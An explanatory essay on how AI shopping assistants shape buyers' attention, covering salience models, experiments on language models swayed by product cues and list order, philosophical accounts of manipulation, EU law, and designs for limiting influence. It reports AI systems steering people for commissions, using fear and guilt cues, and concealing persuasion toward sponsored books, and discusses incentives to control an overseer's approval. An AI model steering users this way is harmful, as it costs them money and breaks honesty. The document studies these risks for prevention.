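An AI assistant can rank every product correctly and still leave a buyer worse off because of which options it shows her together. Guo, Xu and Zhang's *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) shows this in a theoretical model based on Bordalo and colleagues' salience theory. Without AI, a buyer in the model compares the two products that a platform sells, while with an AI assistant she compares the two that are truly best for her, including any sold elsewhere. Either way, she gives too much weight to price or quality, whichever stands out.

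This invented example uses the salience formula for the two wines. A shopper can buy coffee machine A, which is worth $100 to her and costs $70, or machine C, which is worth $40 to her and costs $30. A is worth 2.5 times as much as C but costs only 2.3 times as much, so quality stands out more than price. She buys A and gains $30.

The assistant then finds machine B, which is worth $80 to her, at another shop for $53, and competition lowers A's price to $68. She would now gain $32 from A and $27 from B, so the assistant correctly lists A first. But A is worth only 1.25 times as much as B and costs 1.28 times as much, so price stands out. With δ at 0.7, she counts A's extra $20 of quality as $16.47 and its extra $15 of price as $17.65. She therefore buys B and gains $27, which is $3 less than she gained before she had an assistant, even though A is now cheaper.

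All her beliefs about the machines are correct, and the assistant has told her nothing false. In Guo and colleagues' model, such losses can occur even when consumers as a group gain from the wider selection and lower prices. The result assumes that people compare products as salience theory predicts, and the laboratory evidence on that theory is mixed.

Guo and colleagues also consider an AI agent that picks the best product itself and asks the buyer only to approve it. In the example, the agent would buy A. The buyer's distorted comparison then no longer determines the choice, but firms can respond by changing their prices. When the agent gives quality its full weight, the seller of a superior product can sometimes charge more, so buyers don't always benefit overall.

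### Agents that choose for people

In that model, the agent knows exactly what the buyer wants and is unaffected by presentation. Real language models are less reliable. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) asked language models to recommend one of two nearly identical products, and added a sentence to one product's description. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. That increase measures how much the sentence is worth to the seller.

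For example, GPT-4o preferred headphones described as a best-seller with over 10,000 buyers until they cost about 13 percent more than the alternative, or roughly $17 on a $130 pair. The equivalent price premium was about 20 percent for an endorsement by audio experts and less than 2 percent for the sentence "Only a few left in stock."

Endorsements and sales figures may be evidence of quality, so an agent that responds to them isn't necessarily making a mistake. Stating the same fact in two ways is a better test of whether presentation alone affects choices. When one pair of headphones carried the sentence "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", GPT-4o preferred the first until it cost 22 percent more. But GPT-4o showed no preference between a percentage and the equivalent fraction, and Llama-3.3-70B showed none between the two sentences about returns.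 So the effect depends heavily on the model, and since GPT-4o dates from 2024, the figures may not apply to newer models.

Buecheler and colleagues also show that choice rates can hide differences in the strength of an influence. At equal prices, GPT-4o almost always chose the product with the best-seller claim, but it also almost always chose a product with an added neutral sentence. The claim offset a price increase of about 13 percent, and the neutral sentence only 2 percent. Scarcity won 95 percent of the time at equal prices, compared with 72 percent for the sentence about buyers keeping the product, yet it offset a much smaller price difference.

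The order of the two products also mattered. GPT-4o chose the first one in 56 percent of trials, and the small model Llama-3.1-8B in about 97 percent. Being first was worth at most about 3 percent of the price for the models that responded most to price, 14 percent for GPT-4o mini, and more than 80 percent for two models that largely ignored price. Whoever sorts the list can therefore influence what an agent buys, even if the person paying never sees the list.

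## When is directing attention manipulation, and when is it help?

An assistant that sorts a list has to put something first, and one that describes a laptop has to mention some feature before the others. Every presentation makes something prominent, so influencing attention can't be wrong in itself. Defenders of nudges often make this point. A doctor has to describe an operation by its survival rate or its death rate, and a cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level.

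*The Ethics of Manipulation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares choosing how to word something to riding in a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, a doctor has to choose some wording, but she is still responsible for the wording she chooses.

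Help and manipulation can work the same way. Suppose a traveller is about to book a $100 flight that is worth $115 to her. She knows the airline will charge $25 for her suitcase, but she isn't thinking about it. A friend's reminder raises her attention weight on the fee from 0 to 1, so the flight's perceived net value falls from $15 to −$10, and she doesn't book.

In an example from Bordalo and colleagues, a salesman truthfully warns a customer that phones break and then sells her overpriced insurance. In a version with invented figures, she already knows that 1 phone in 10 breaks within a year and that a repair costs $200, so the insurance is worth $20 to her, but it costs $30. At first she gives breakage a weight of 0.5, so the insurance seems worth only $10. With full attention, a weight of 1, she would value it at $20 and still refuse it. But the salesman's stories of cracked screens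 raise the weight to 1.6, so she values the insurance at $32 and buys it.

Both speakers told the listener only true things she already knew, and each changed her choice by making her think more about a cost she had been neglecting. Yet the friend saved the traveller $10, while the salesman cost his customer $10. The speaker's motive doesn't fully explain the difference, because a rival airline could send the same reminder to win the booking, and the traveller would still save $10.

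### Five accounts of manipulation

One common view is that manipulators bypass a person's reason. In the strict sense, this means they produce behaviour without any deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. The salesman didn't do that, since his customer thought about the risk and the price before she decided. In a looser sense, introducing any non-rational influence into a person's deliberation counts as bypassing reason. The salesman can then count as a manipulator even if his customer believed nothing false, but so may people who dress up for a job interview, and perhaps even the friend, whose reminder gave the traveller no new information.

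The philosopher Moti Gorin argues that manipulation need not bypass reason. In his example, a man stands to inherit a fortune from someone who believes life would be meaningless without God. The heir offers him sound arguments against God's existence, hoping they will lead him to kill himself, and they do. The arguments fully engage the victim's reason, but the heir still seems to have manipulated him.

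Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery. If trickery means causing false beliefs, the salesman does not manipulate his customer. Robert Noggle proposed a broader version in 1996, in which beliefs, desires and emotions all have standards, and a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, and attention falls short if the person concentrates too much on something that matters less to the choice. By this test, the salesman manipulates his customer when he raises the weight she gives breakage above 1, whereas the friend only raises the weight the traveller gives the fee to where it should be.

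Noggle's followers and critics disagree about whose standards determine how much attention a fact deserves. If they are the speaker's own, the salesman manipulates only if he thinks breakage deserves less attention than he is drawing to it. A salesman who sincerely believes that everyone needs insurance would not be manipulating his customer, although the customer would lose the same $10. If the standards are objective, his sincerity doesn't matter, but someone has to establish how much attention a fact deserves. That is easy for a repair bill but much harder for a laptop's design, because only the buyer can say what design is worth to her, and her answer may depend on what she has just been looking at.

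Critics usually object that the trickery view leaves out tactics such as peer pressure and emotional blackmail, which need not trick anyone. A third account therefore defines manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, as when a patient takes a drug because her doctor will be upset if she refuses. This account doesn't require a false belief either. But a shift in attention doesn't make the consequences of refusing any worse, so on this account the salesman would be manipulating his customer only if he also made the customer feel foolish for saying no. Most philosophers who write about pressure regard it as one form of manipulation among several.

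Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that intentionally exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. The person isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it. This definition fits some rankings well, because a buyer can see which laptop is first without realising that its position affected her choice. It doesn't require her to hold a false belief. The main objection is that guilt trips and nagging are manipulative but hard to miss. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024), a blog post, rejects covertness as a requirement for this reason.

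Hidden influence can also be helpful. A travel site that sorts flights by total price, including baggage, without telling its users may save them money. Only the account's condition about exploiting weaknesses keeps this from counting as manipulation, so in this case hiddenness isn't what separates manipulation from help.

In Michael Klenk's account, a manipulator uses a method of influence without caring whether it reveals reasons for the other person to do what the manipulator wants. The salesman tells his stories because they sell insurance, and would tell them to any customer. The friend mentions the suitcase because the fee is a reason not to book. In this account too, manipulation does not require a false belief.

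On this account, one of two identical messages can be manipulative while the other is not. If the rival airline sends its reminder to everyone without caring whether the fee matters to them, it manipulates even the traveller it helps. Critics may find that implausible, although a defender could reply that the airline helped her only by luck.

Klenk's account has an advantage when software chooses the presentation. The Cardiff post describes automated A/B tests, in which a website shows two designs to random groups of visitors and then adopts the one that performs better. The winning design may exploit visitors even though the designer only wanted a good website. Accounts that require an intention to mislead have trouble classifying this case as manipulation. Indifference is easier to establish than intention, because a test that measures only sales does not show whether the winning design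 helps anyone see a good reason to buy.

Noggle's and Klenk's accounts of manipulation are the most useful for judging shifts in attention. Noggle's concerns whether the influencer is trying to push attention away from where it should be, and Klenk's concerns how the influencer chose what to emphasize. Accuracy prompts are not manipulative under either account if the people who see them care about sharing the truth.

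### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Philosophers developed these accounts mainly for people, who have motives and can usually explain them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) looks for properties that researchers might be able to measure in software. It describes four dimensions on which definitions of manipulation differ (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) but doesn't settle on a definition. Suppose one AI assistant gives the baggage reminder and another gives the phone warning.

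A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so increases its reward in training. In a causal diagram, this incentive is a path from the system's output, through the person's state of mind, to the reward. An assistant rewarded for each insurance sale has such a path, which runs through the customer's attention to breakage. But an assistant rewarded for satisfied travellers has one too, because drawing their attention to the fee leads to better bookings. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that software for ordering maths exercises would be useless if it had no incentive to influence students.

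Knowing a system's incentives is not enough to identify manipulation, because the system may fail to act on them, for example after too little training, or may influence people harmfully by chance. Incentives still matter to developers, because changing them can prevent a system from learning manipulative behaviour. They also resemble the condition in Kenton and colleagues' definition that the person's response must benefit the system.

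In this framework, a system intends an influence if researchers can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, whether or not it has a mind. One proposed test is to change how the system's actions affect the world and see whether it adapts. For example, testers could move a laptop assistant's commission from the stylish laptop M to laptop O, which is cheaper to run, and then retrain the assistant. If it switches its emphasis from design to upkeep, it is probably choosing the emphasis to earn the commission. If it keeps praising M's design, it may only be imitating the advertisements in its training data. Carroll and colleagues stress that researchers haven't agreed on how to measure intent. Even a reliable test would not distinguish between the two assistants if both had planned their messages.

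Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Shifts in attention are often highly covert. The phone customer hears every word of the warning, but may not notice that it has made her give too much weight to the cost of breakage. Asking people whether they noticed an influence isn't a reliable measure, because they may misunderstand the system, and the question may prompt them to say yes. Carroll and colleagues suggest that someone who knows about an influence and meaningfully agrees to it is being persuaded rather than manipulated. A traveller who asks an assistant to remind her about fees has agreed in this way.

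Harm is the dimension that clearly separates the two cases. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition by which an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. The phone customer would have been $10 better off without the warning, and the traveller would have been $10 worse off without the reminder.

Outside such simple examples, it is hard to say what would have happened without the influence. If we compare people with how they were before they used the system, every change looks suspect, including useful ones. If we compare them with people who use no recommender, we have to choose what replaces it. Carroll and colleagues mention a random list, a reverse-chronological list, a competitor's system and no platform at all. For a shopping assistant, each of these would direct attention in its own way, so none is neutral.

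Harm also can't be the only test, because manipulation sometimes benefits people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of manipulating a friend so that she doesn't text an abusive former partner. The manipulation may be justified, but persuading her with reasons would still be better. A shopping assistant that frightened people into buying insurance they needed would raise the same concern.

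### What European law covers

European law doesn't adopt any one of these accounts. Three measures, one of them still a proposal, deal with presentation, and none requires a false belief in every case.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it require a false belief? | Does it cover AI assistants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks | No | Probably only as part of a platform |
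| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Those who supply or use AI systems in the EU | No | Yes, if significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
| Proposed Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 | Traders with online interfaces for EU consumers | No | Probably, when a trader offers one to consumers |
| Proposed Digital Fairness Act, Article 26 | Traders that offer consumers software able to make contracts | No | Yes, if the assistant can buy things |

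Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to design or run their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or that otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. A design can therefore break the rule without deceiving anyone. The article also allows the European Commission to issue guidelines on particular practices, and one that it names is giving some choices more prominence when asking a user for a decision. Prominence can therefore break the rule, though it isn't illegal in itself.

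The article has a large exception for shopping. It excludes practices covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or EU data protection law, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. A marketplace that highlights a laptop's design to sell it is using a commercial practice, so the directive would normally apply instead. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue that the Digital Services Act's scope and enforcement are not enough to prevent harm from manipulative design.

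Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act applies to any AI system, including assistants that don't belong to a platform. It prohibits subliminal techniques and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, but only when they have the aim or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must also make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

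The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the article list misdirection, which means drawing attention to one thing so that people don't notice another, as an example of a subliminal technique. Displaying a laptop's design while hiding its upkeep is close to this. But a buyer who ends up with a laptop worth $30 less to her has probably not suffered significant harm. The article is more likely to apply when the choice concerns someone's health or life savings. The Act's preamble also says that common and legitimate commercial practices, including in advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

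### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on 11 November, would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* reported that the member states and the European Parliament had yet to give their views. The text could still change, and its rules would apply only 12 months after it entered into force.

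The proposal keeps the substance of the directive's tests for unfair practices, which Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) summarises. A practice can be misleading even if every statement in it is accurate, but only if it deceives the average consumer or is likely to. A trader can also mislead by hiding material information, or by giving it unclearly or too late. A more general test covers practices that fall short of professional diligence and materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. That test could apply to the phone salesman even if he creates no false belief, though he could reply that honest shops routinely warn customers about breakage.

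The average consumer is an awkward standard for judging an assistant that writes a different description for each person. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who argues that tests based on a reasonable person don't work well when an advertisement targets one individual at a particular moment. A company may also generate so many versions that it can't monitor them all.

Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would extend a ban like the one in the Digital Services Act to every trader with an online interface, closing the gap for shopping. It would cover designs that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Ten specific dark patterns would be unfair in all circumstances. They include presenting a refusal as the wrong choice and making the highlighted option seem like the only one, according to CIOtrends'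 *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. A leaked draft also listed repeated warnings about limited stock during checkout, according to Mediafax's *Abonamente greu de anulat, reduceri false și notificări înșelătoare*. Making one option more prominent isn't in itself one of the ten, so an authority would have to show that it breaks the general ban.

The Commission could add patterns to the list without new legislation. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this power but want it to cover the whole blacklist, including practices outside digital markets.

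The proposal would also restrict drip pricing, in which unavoidable fees appear only late in a purchase, and which StubHub tested on its customers. Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) reports that the proposal lists drip pricing as a misleading practice. The ban would apply even though StubHub's buyers saw the full price before paying, because it regulates when a seller shows a fact as well as whether he shows it.

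Article 26 covers AI agents that can make contracts for consumers. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that a consumer would choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some, or none. If the agent's provider was paid for proposing a contract or had a conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent would have to disclose this and ask the consumer to confirm the purchase, even if she had chosen to confirm none. CIOtrends reports one law firm's view that the text leaves open whether this covers commission that a merchant pays only after a sale, or a shop's own agent.

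Disclosure may not undo the influence, since the warning and labels in the eBook experiment had no clear effect on how many people chose a sponsored book. The disclosure rule also applies only when there is a payment or a conflict of interest. If an agent favours a product because it came first in a list, as several models in Buecheler and colleagues' study did, its provider may have nothing to disclose.

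## What could a guarantee that covers attention say?

Disclosing a commission warns a buyer that someone may be steering her, but it doesn't limit how far they can steer her. A developer who wanted to promise such a limit could try at least four designs.

| Design | The promise | What the developer must know about people | How to check it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable choices | Changing the presentation changes what people choose by at most ε | What a sample of them choose | Randomised experiments | Effects on different people cancel out, or every tested presentation has the same slant |
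| Worst-case bound | No presentation can reverse the choice a person would make with full attention | What each attribute is worth to her, and the lowest weight she will give it | Arithmetic on each pair of options | Close choices get no protection |
| Output rules | Every option gets equal prominence, or an equal chance of coming first | Nothing | Inspecting the outputs | An output can follow the rules and still steer her |
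| No incentive | Training never rewards the assistant for shifting attention | How her attention would have developed without the assistant's influence | Inspecting the training method | Outputs shift her attention anyway |

Stable choices and the worst-case bound are choice guarantees in the strict sense. Output rules and changes to training restrict the assistant, but they don't guarantee a limit on how far people's choices move.

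### Stable choices

Write F for the set of presentations that the developer allows, and P(x | A, f) for the share of people who choose option x from the set A under presentation f. The promise is that

|P(x | A, f) − P(x | A, g)| ≤ ε for every option x and every f and g in F

If ε is 5 percentage points and 40 percent of people buy laptop M after reading a plain table, then between 35 and 45 percent must buy it under every other allowed presentation. The developer can make this promise without a theory of attention because it concerns only what people do.

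The pairs of A and f come from Salant and Rubinstein, whose examples show that a guarantee can depend on what F contains. In one, a person multiplies each option's appeal by the number of advertisements for it. If O's appeal is 3 and M's is 2, she buys O until M has more than one and a half times as many advertisements. A developer could promise that she would always choose O if it allowed only equal advertising, but not if it allowed any amount. Salant and Rubinstein also prove that if an observer sees people's choices but not the frames, any pattern of varying choices is consistent with framing. An auditor therefore needs a record of what each customer saw as well as what she bought.

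In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) turn a similar idea into a rule about welfare. They call anything about a choice that may affect behaviour, but shouldn't affect how an outside planner judges the result, an "ancillary condition". Under their rule, option x is unambiguously better than y if the person never picks y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions. If her choices conflict, the rule leaves the ranking open.

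They suggest separating an ancillary condition from a real feature of an option by imagining that someone else makes the choice for her. A car is still red if a planner picks it, so its colour is a feature of the car. The size of the type in which she read its price no longer matters once the planner is choosing, so it is an ancillary condition.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that their rule never ranks options in a circle, and that any other rule that never overrules a person's choices ranks fewer options. But because their rule never overrules a choice, it can't rank the two laptops when the buyer picks O from the table and M from the window display. Neither is unambiguously better, so the rule accepts both. To conclude that the display misled her, someone has to exclude the choice she made from it from the evidence. Bernheim and Rangel allow this for situations that confuse or manipulate people,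 but they want the reasons stated openly and, where possible, based on objective criteria.

The rule is more useful when presentation can shift attention only slightly. If every allowed presentation keeps the buyer's weight on upkeep above 0.77 and her other weights at 1, she always chooses O, and nobody has to exclude anything.

Even a perfectly stable choice might not show what is good for her. Salant and Rubinstein warn that equating choices with well-being requires a strong assumption. *Decisions with Endogenous Frames* criticises both models and argues that frames matter for welfare even when the person can't control them when choosing. If so, two presentations could lead her to the same purchase and still not be equally good for her.

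### Testing whether choices are stable

To test such a guarantee, a developer first has to produce versions of a text that differ in emphasis but not in content. *Framing Matters* (2026) reframes dilemmas, for example by adding vivid detail or long-term cues, and scores each version partly on whether it preserves the facts. Yet one version with full marks calls a choice the "guaranteed path" to securing countless future lives, while another, apparently of the same dilemma, says the choice has only "the potential" to save them. A reader could reasonably take those as different facts.

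The developer also needs a suitable measure of stability. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) proposes assigning people to versions of a task that vary the AI's apparent expertise, its emotional tone, signs of popularity and deadlines. Its stability score is 1 minus the ratio of the average change in behaviour to the standard deviation of the changes, and lower scores are meant to indicate more stable resistance. But three versions that shift choices by 19, 20 and 21 points would score −19, while three that shift them by 0, 1 and 2 points would score 0. Large, uniform effects therefore count as more stable than small ones. A limit on the largest difference between any two presentations avoids this problem.

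Testing such a limit takes many people. Suppose half of all buyers choose M under one presentation, and the developer wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of 5 points under another. With the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570 people

Detecting a 1-point shift takes 25 times as many people as detecting a 5-point shift, or about 39,000 per group. These figures are for a single pair of presentations. Ten presentations make 45 pairs. If the developer divides the 5 percent risk of a false positive among them, detecting a 5-point shift takes about 3,400 people per group, or about 34,000 for the whole experiment.

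Failing to detect a shift doesn't prove that it is small. To support the promise, the developer has to show that the shift is below 5 points, which is harder the closer the true shift is to 5. If the true shift is 3 points, an experiment needs about 7,700 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of showing that it is below 5. The result would still cover only one set of laptops, while an assistant can write a new description for every customer.

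Simulated customers would be cheaper than real ones, but they may not behave like them. Akbulut and colleagues found that models used manipulative cues more often with simulated participants than with people, probably because the two groups interact with models differently.

Averages can also hide large effects on individuals. If a new layout moves 20 percent of buyers from O to M and another 20 percent from M to O, the shares stay the same and the promise holds, although 40 percent of buyers have changed their choice. Showing each person both layouts could reveal this, but people may remember their first answer. Testing separate groups, such as new and experienced buyers, helps only if the developer knows which groups react differently, and each group needs its own large sample.

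### A worst-case bound

The attention-weighted formula offers a way to protect an individual without running an experiment on every screen. Suppose a buyer gives each attribute a weight between a minimum θ_min and 1, and uses the same default values for both laptops. The defaults cancel when she compares the laptops, so O's perceived lead over M is its advantages minus its disadvantages, each multiplied by her weight on that attribute.

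O costs $200 less to buy and $130 less to maintain, so its advantages total $330. Its one disadvantage is that M's quality is worth $300 more to her. The worst possible presentation would give O's advantages the minimum weight and its disadvantage full weight. O still leads if

330 × θ_min > 300, or θ_min > 300/330 ≈ 0.91

In general, she is certain to choose the better option if θ_min is greater than that option's total disadvantages divided by its total advantages. If her choices are also partly random, the bound makes the better option more likely but not certain.

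People's attention weights are often far below 0.91. If we count the strongest response among Conlon's participants as full attention, their weights on the other attributes ranged from 0.11 to 0.75. The lowest was for the lottery, which wasn't on the decision screen, so a developer who kept every attribute visible might get a higher minimum. But the boxes were on the screen, and their weight was only about 0.35. With that as the minimum, O would be safe only if M's better quality were worth less than about $115 to her.

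The bound therefore can't rule out mistakes in close choices, but those mistakes also cost less. A presentation can reverse a buyer's choice only if the better option's disadvantages are at least θ_min times its advantages. Her loss is then at most (1 − θ_min) times the advantages. If θ_min is 0.9, the laptop buyer could lose at most $33, and choosing M actually costs her $30. If θ_min is 0.35, the limit is about $215, which is a large loss on a $500 laptop.

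The bound also assumes that no weight exceeds 1 and that the buyer uses the same default values for both laptops, and these assumptions may not hold. In salience theory, a striking attribute can have a weight above 1, so the developer has to divide the lowest possible weight by the highest and compare that ratio with 0.91. With δ at 0.7, as in the wine example, the ratio is only 0.7. If the buyer vaguely assumes that the expensive laptop is cheap to maintain, and so swaps the two upkeep figures when she isn't attending to them, she needs a weight on upkeep of at least 0.88 to choose O, even with full attention to everything else, compared with 0.77 when the defaults are shared.

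Checking the bound takes only arithmetic, but the inputs are hard to get. The developer has to know how much this buyer values better design, and can't learn that from her purchases without a method like Conlon's for separating attention from preference. The minimum weight is even less certain. Numerical estimates come mainly from studies of coins and coloured boxes, sales taxes on cheap goods, and gambles. Ellis and Masatlioglu give a theoretical basis for studying salience through people's choices, but a developer would still have to measure the weights. The experiments with eBooks and hotels didn't estimate any weights, so there is little basis for choosing a minimum for someone talking to an AI assistant.

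### Rules about outputs

A developer who can't measure attention could set rules for what the assistant displays. The rules might require it to list the same attributes for every laptop, describe each at similar length, and put the laptops in random order. An auditor could check all this without knowing anything about the buyer.

*Towards Selection as Power* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents that choose which options a person sees, using rules that call for random ordering and balanced reasons for each option. The paper gives no worst-case limit on how concentrated the agent's selections can become. Its experiments didn't test how people respond, so it is still unknown whether these rules reduce manipulation.

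When laptops are listed in random order, the first one still has an advantage, but the developer can't sell that position. Each laptop has the same chance of being first, though every buyer still sees one laptop before the others. A promise to randomize the order is therefore fair to sellers but may not protect buyers.

A rule that forbids selection also removes most of the benefit of an assistant, because people use assistants to narrow the options. If a travel site shuffled 400 hotels and showed ten per page, the best hotel for a traveller would be on the first page only one time in 40.

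A better rule might allow the assistant to sort options when one is clearly better for the buyer and require it to shuffle those that are nearly tied. The worst-case bound can't protect close choices, and the buyer loses little if the slightly worse option comes first. The developer would still need to estimate what the buyer values, and an assistant earning a commission could exaggerate how close two options were.

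Rules about length and layout also miss other kinds of emphasis. In the eBook experiment, the models that concealed their persuasion were subject to a length rule, yet they still led more people to sponsored books than placement alone did. A developer could also ban particular tactics. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to look for manipulative cues in conversations about public policy. It found them in 30.3 percent of responses when the model in the conversation was explicitly told to use them, and in 8.8 percent when that model was given only a persuasive goal. The most common cues were appeals to fear and guilt and attacks on other groups. A filter for these would flag frightening stories about cracked screens, but not a beautiful photograph of laptop M.

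Another kind of rule lets people undo a choice. In Salant and Siegel's *Contracts with Framing* (2018), a seller's framing temporarily makes a product more attractive, and buyers can cancel once the effect wears off. Salant and Siegel expect it to wear off because the frame is irrelevant to the product's value and buyers see it only at the point of sale. A right to cancel wouldn't require anyone to decide in advance which presentations are misleading.

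This rule has limits too. In Salant and Siegel's model, sellers anticipate cancellations and design their contracts accordingly. Moderate framing lowers total welfare in regulated markets where buyers are alike, but raises it in markets where they differ and few have a low willingness to pay. An assistant consulted every day could also repeat the same emphasis after the sale, so the effect might not fade. A right to cancel also doesn't help a buyer whose flight has already left.

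### Removing the incentive

The developer could also change what the assistant learns to do. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose this for "delicate" parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, where a good reward is hard to write down and deliberate interference can easily cause harm. Their method trains the system so that it gains nothing by changing those beliefs, and it doesn't require the developer to decide which beliefs people should have.

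To apply the method to a laptop assistant that earns a commission on M, the developer would include the buyer's attention weights in the delicate state. The next step is to choose a default output, such as a plain table, and estimate what her weights would be after she had seen it. In training, the assistant tries other outputs, but its reward for each is

the expected commission if the output had its other effects and her attention stayed as it would be after the default

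If she would give upkeep full weight after reading the table, the training calculation uses a weight of 1, at which she prefers O. The assistant therefore earns nothing from the window display, even though the display might persuade a real buyer to choose M. The assistant could still earn the commission by finding a shop that sells M for $40 less, since M would then be the better purchase.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that their objective removes the incentive to control the delicate state, and illustrate the result with a simulation. An agent's task is to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and gets a reward of 10. An agent trained with a path-specific objective takes the long way round for a reward of 1, because its rewards during training are calculated as if the person stayed on the path.

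Removing a system's incentive to influence people doesn't stop it from influencing them. In a second simulation, a recommender suggested articles to users who became more interested in whatever topics it showed them. The new objective slowed the drift in their preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a requirement that the delicate state be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Attention probably isn't stable in this sense, since Conlon's messages shifted it even though a computer had picked them at random.

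The method is also hard to apply to real people. Except for effects within a single time step, experiments can't identify the quantity the objective requires, so developers have to rely on simulations or further assumptions. They also have to observe at least part of the person's psychological state and draw a causal diagram that separates it from everything else. In their work on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues point out that even beliefs and preferences are difficult to separate in such a diagram. To cover attention, developers would have to separate it from both.

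*MONA* (2025) introduces a related method, which trains a system to optimise one step at a time, with an overseer's approval as part of the reward. Its main theorem is that the system has an incentive to control the current state and the current rewards, including the approval, but not later ones. This could prevent an assistant from learning to spend weeks getting a customer used to ignoring running costs. The assistant would still have an incentive to use a window display that works immediately, unless the overseer disapproved of it.

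In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compare eight objectives for systems that can change how people evaluate outcomes. Their model covers anything that affects a person's evaluations, so it can include attention. One objective, which resembles Farquhar and colleagues' approach, judges outcomes by how the person would have evaluated them without the system. They find that every objective either permits undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy.

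The most protective of the eight requires the system to do at least as well as inaction according to every set of evaluations the person could come to have. Suppose the laptop buyer would choose O without an assistant. The assistant may not move her to M, because M is worth $30 less to her than O when she is fully attentive. But it may move her to a laptop that is identical to O but $20 cheaper, because that is better however much weight she gives upkeep. This requirement closely resembles Bernheim and Rangel's rule and has the same weakness when a person's evaluations conflict.

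### Choosing the reference presentation

Each of these designs compares the assistant with a standard that the developer has to choose. The allowed presentations may all omit upkeep, in which case people's choices could stay the same across every layout and still be poor. Equal prominence requires a list of the attributes that deserve it. The worst-case bound uses full attention as its standard, but nobody gives full attention to every feature of a laptop, and most people wouldn't want to.

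With path-specific objectives, the default can remove the incentive to help. If the buyer would otherwise have been standing in front of the shop window, a developer might reasonably estimate her natural weight on upkeep at 0.5. Training would then calculate the assistant's reward with her weight fixed at 0.5, whatever the assistant told her. Even if the reward were her satisfaction with the purchase, the assistant would gain nothing extra by reminding her what M costs to maintain. It would likewise have no reason to remind a traveller about the fee for her suitcase. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a baseline of inaction is hard to define in practice, and that relying on it gives up the chance to improve on what would have happened anyway.

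For some decisions, theory may supply a less arbitrary reference. Leland, Schneider and Wilcox's *Minimal Frames and Transparent Frames for Risk, Time, and Uncertainty* formally defines a transparent presentation for choices that involve risk or delay. It proves that this presentation is unique and provides algorithms for constructing it, so a developer who adopted the definition couldn't choose among several neutral-looking layouts. The paper's experiment confirmed most of its predictions about how presentation affects choices under risk. The definition could help an assistant compare insurance policies or savings plans, but it doesn't determine how prominently to show a laptop's design.

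For purchases like that, the person could set the reference herself. Before she starts shopping, she could ask the assistant to always include three years of upkeep in the price, and an auditor could check whether it did. Her request could depend on how the settings page described the choice, but she could make it before the assistant had a particular laptop to sell her.
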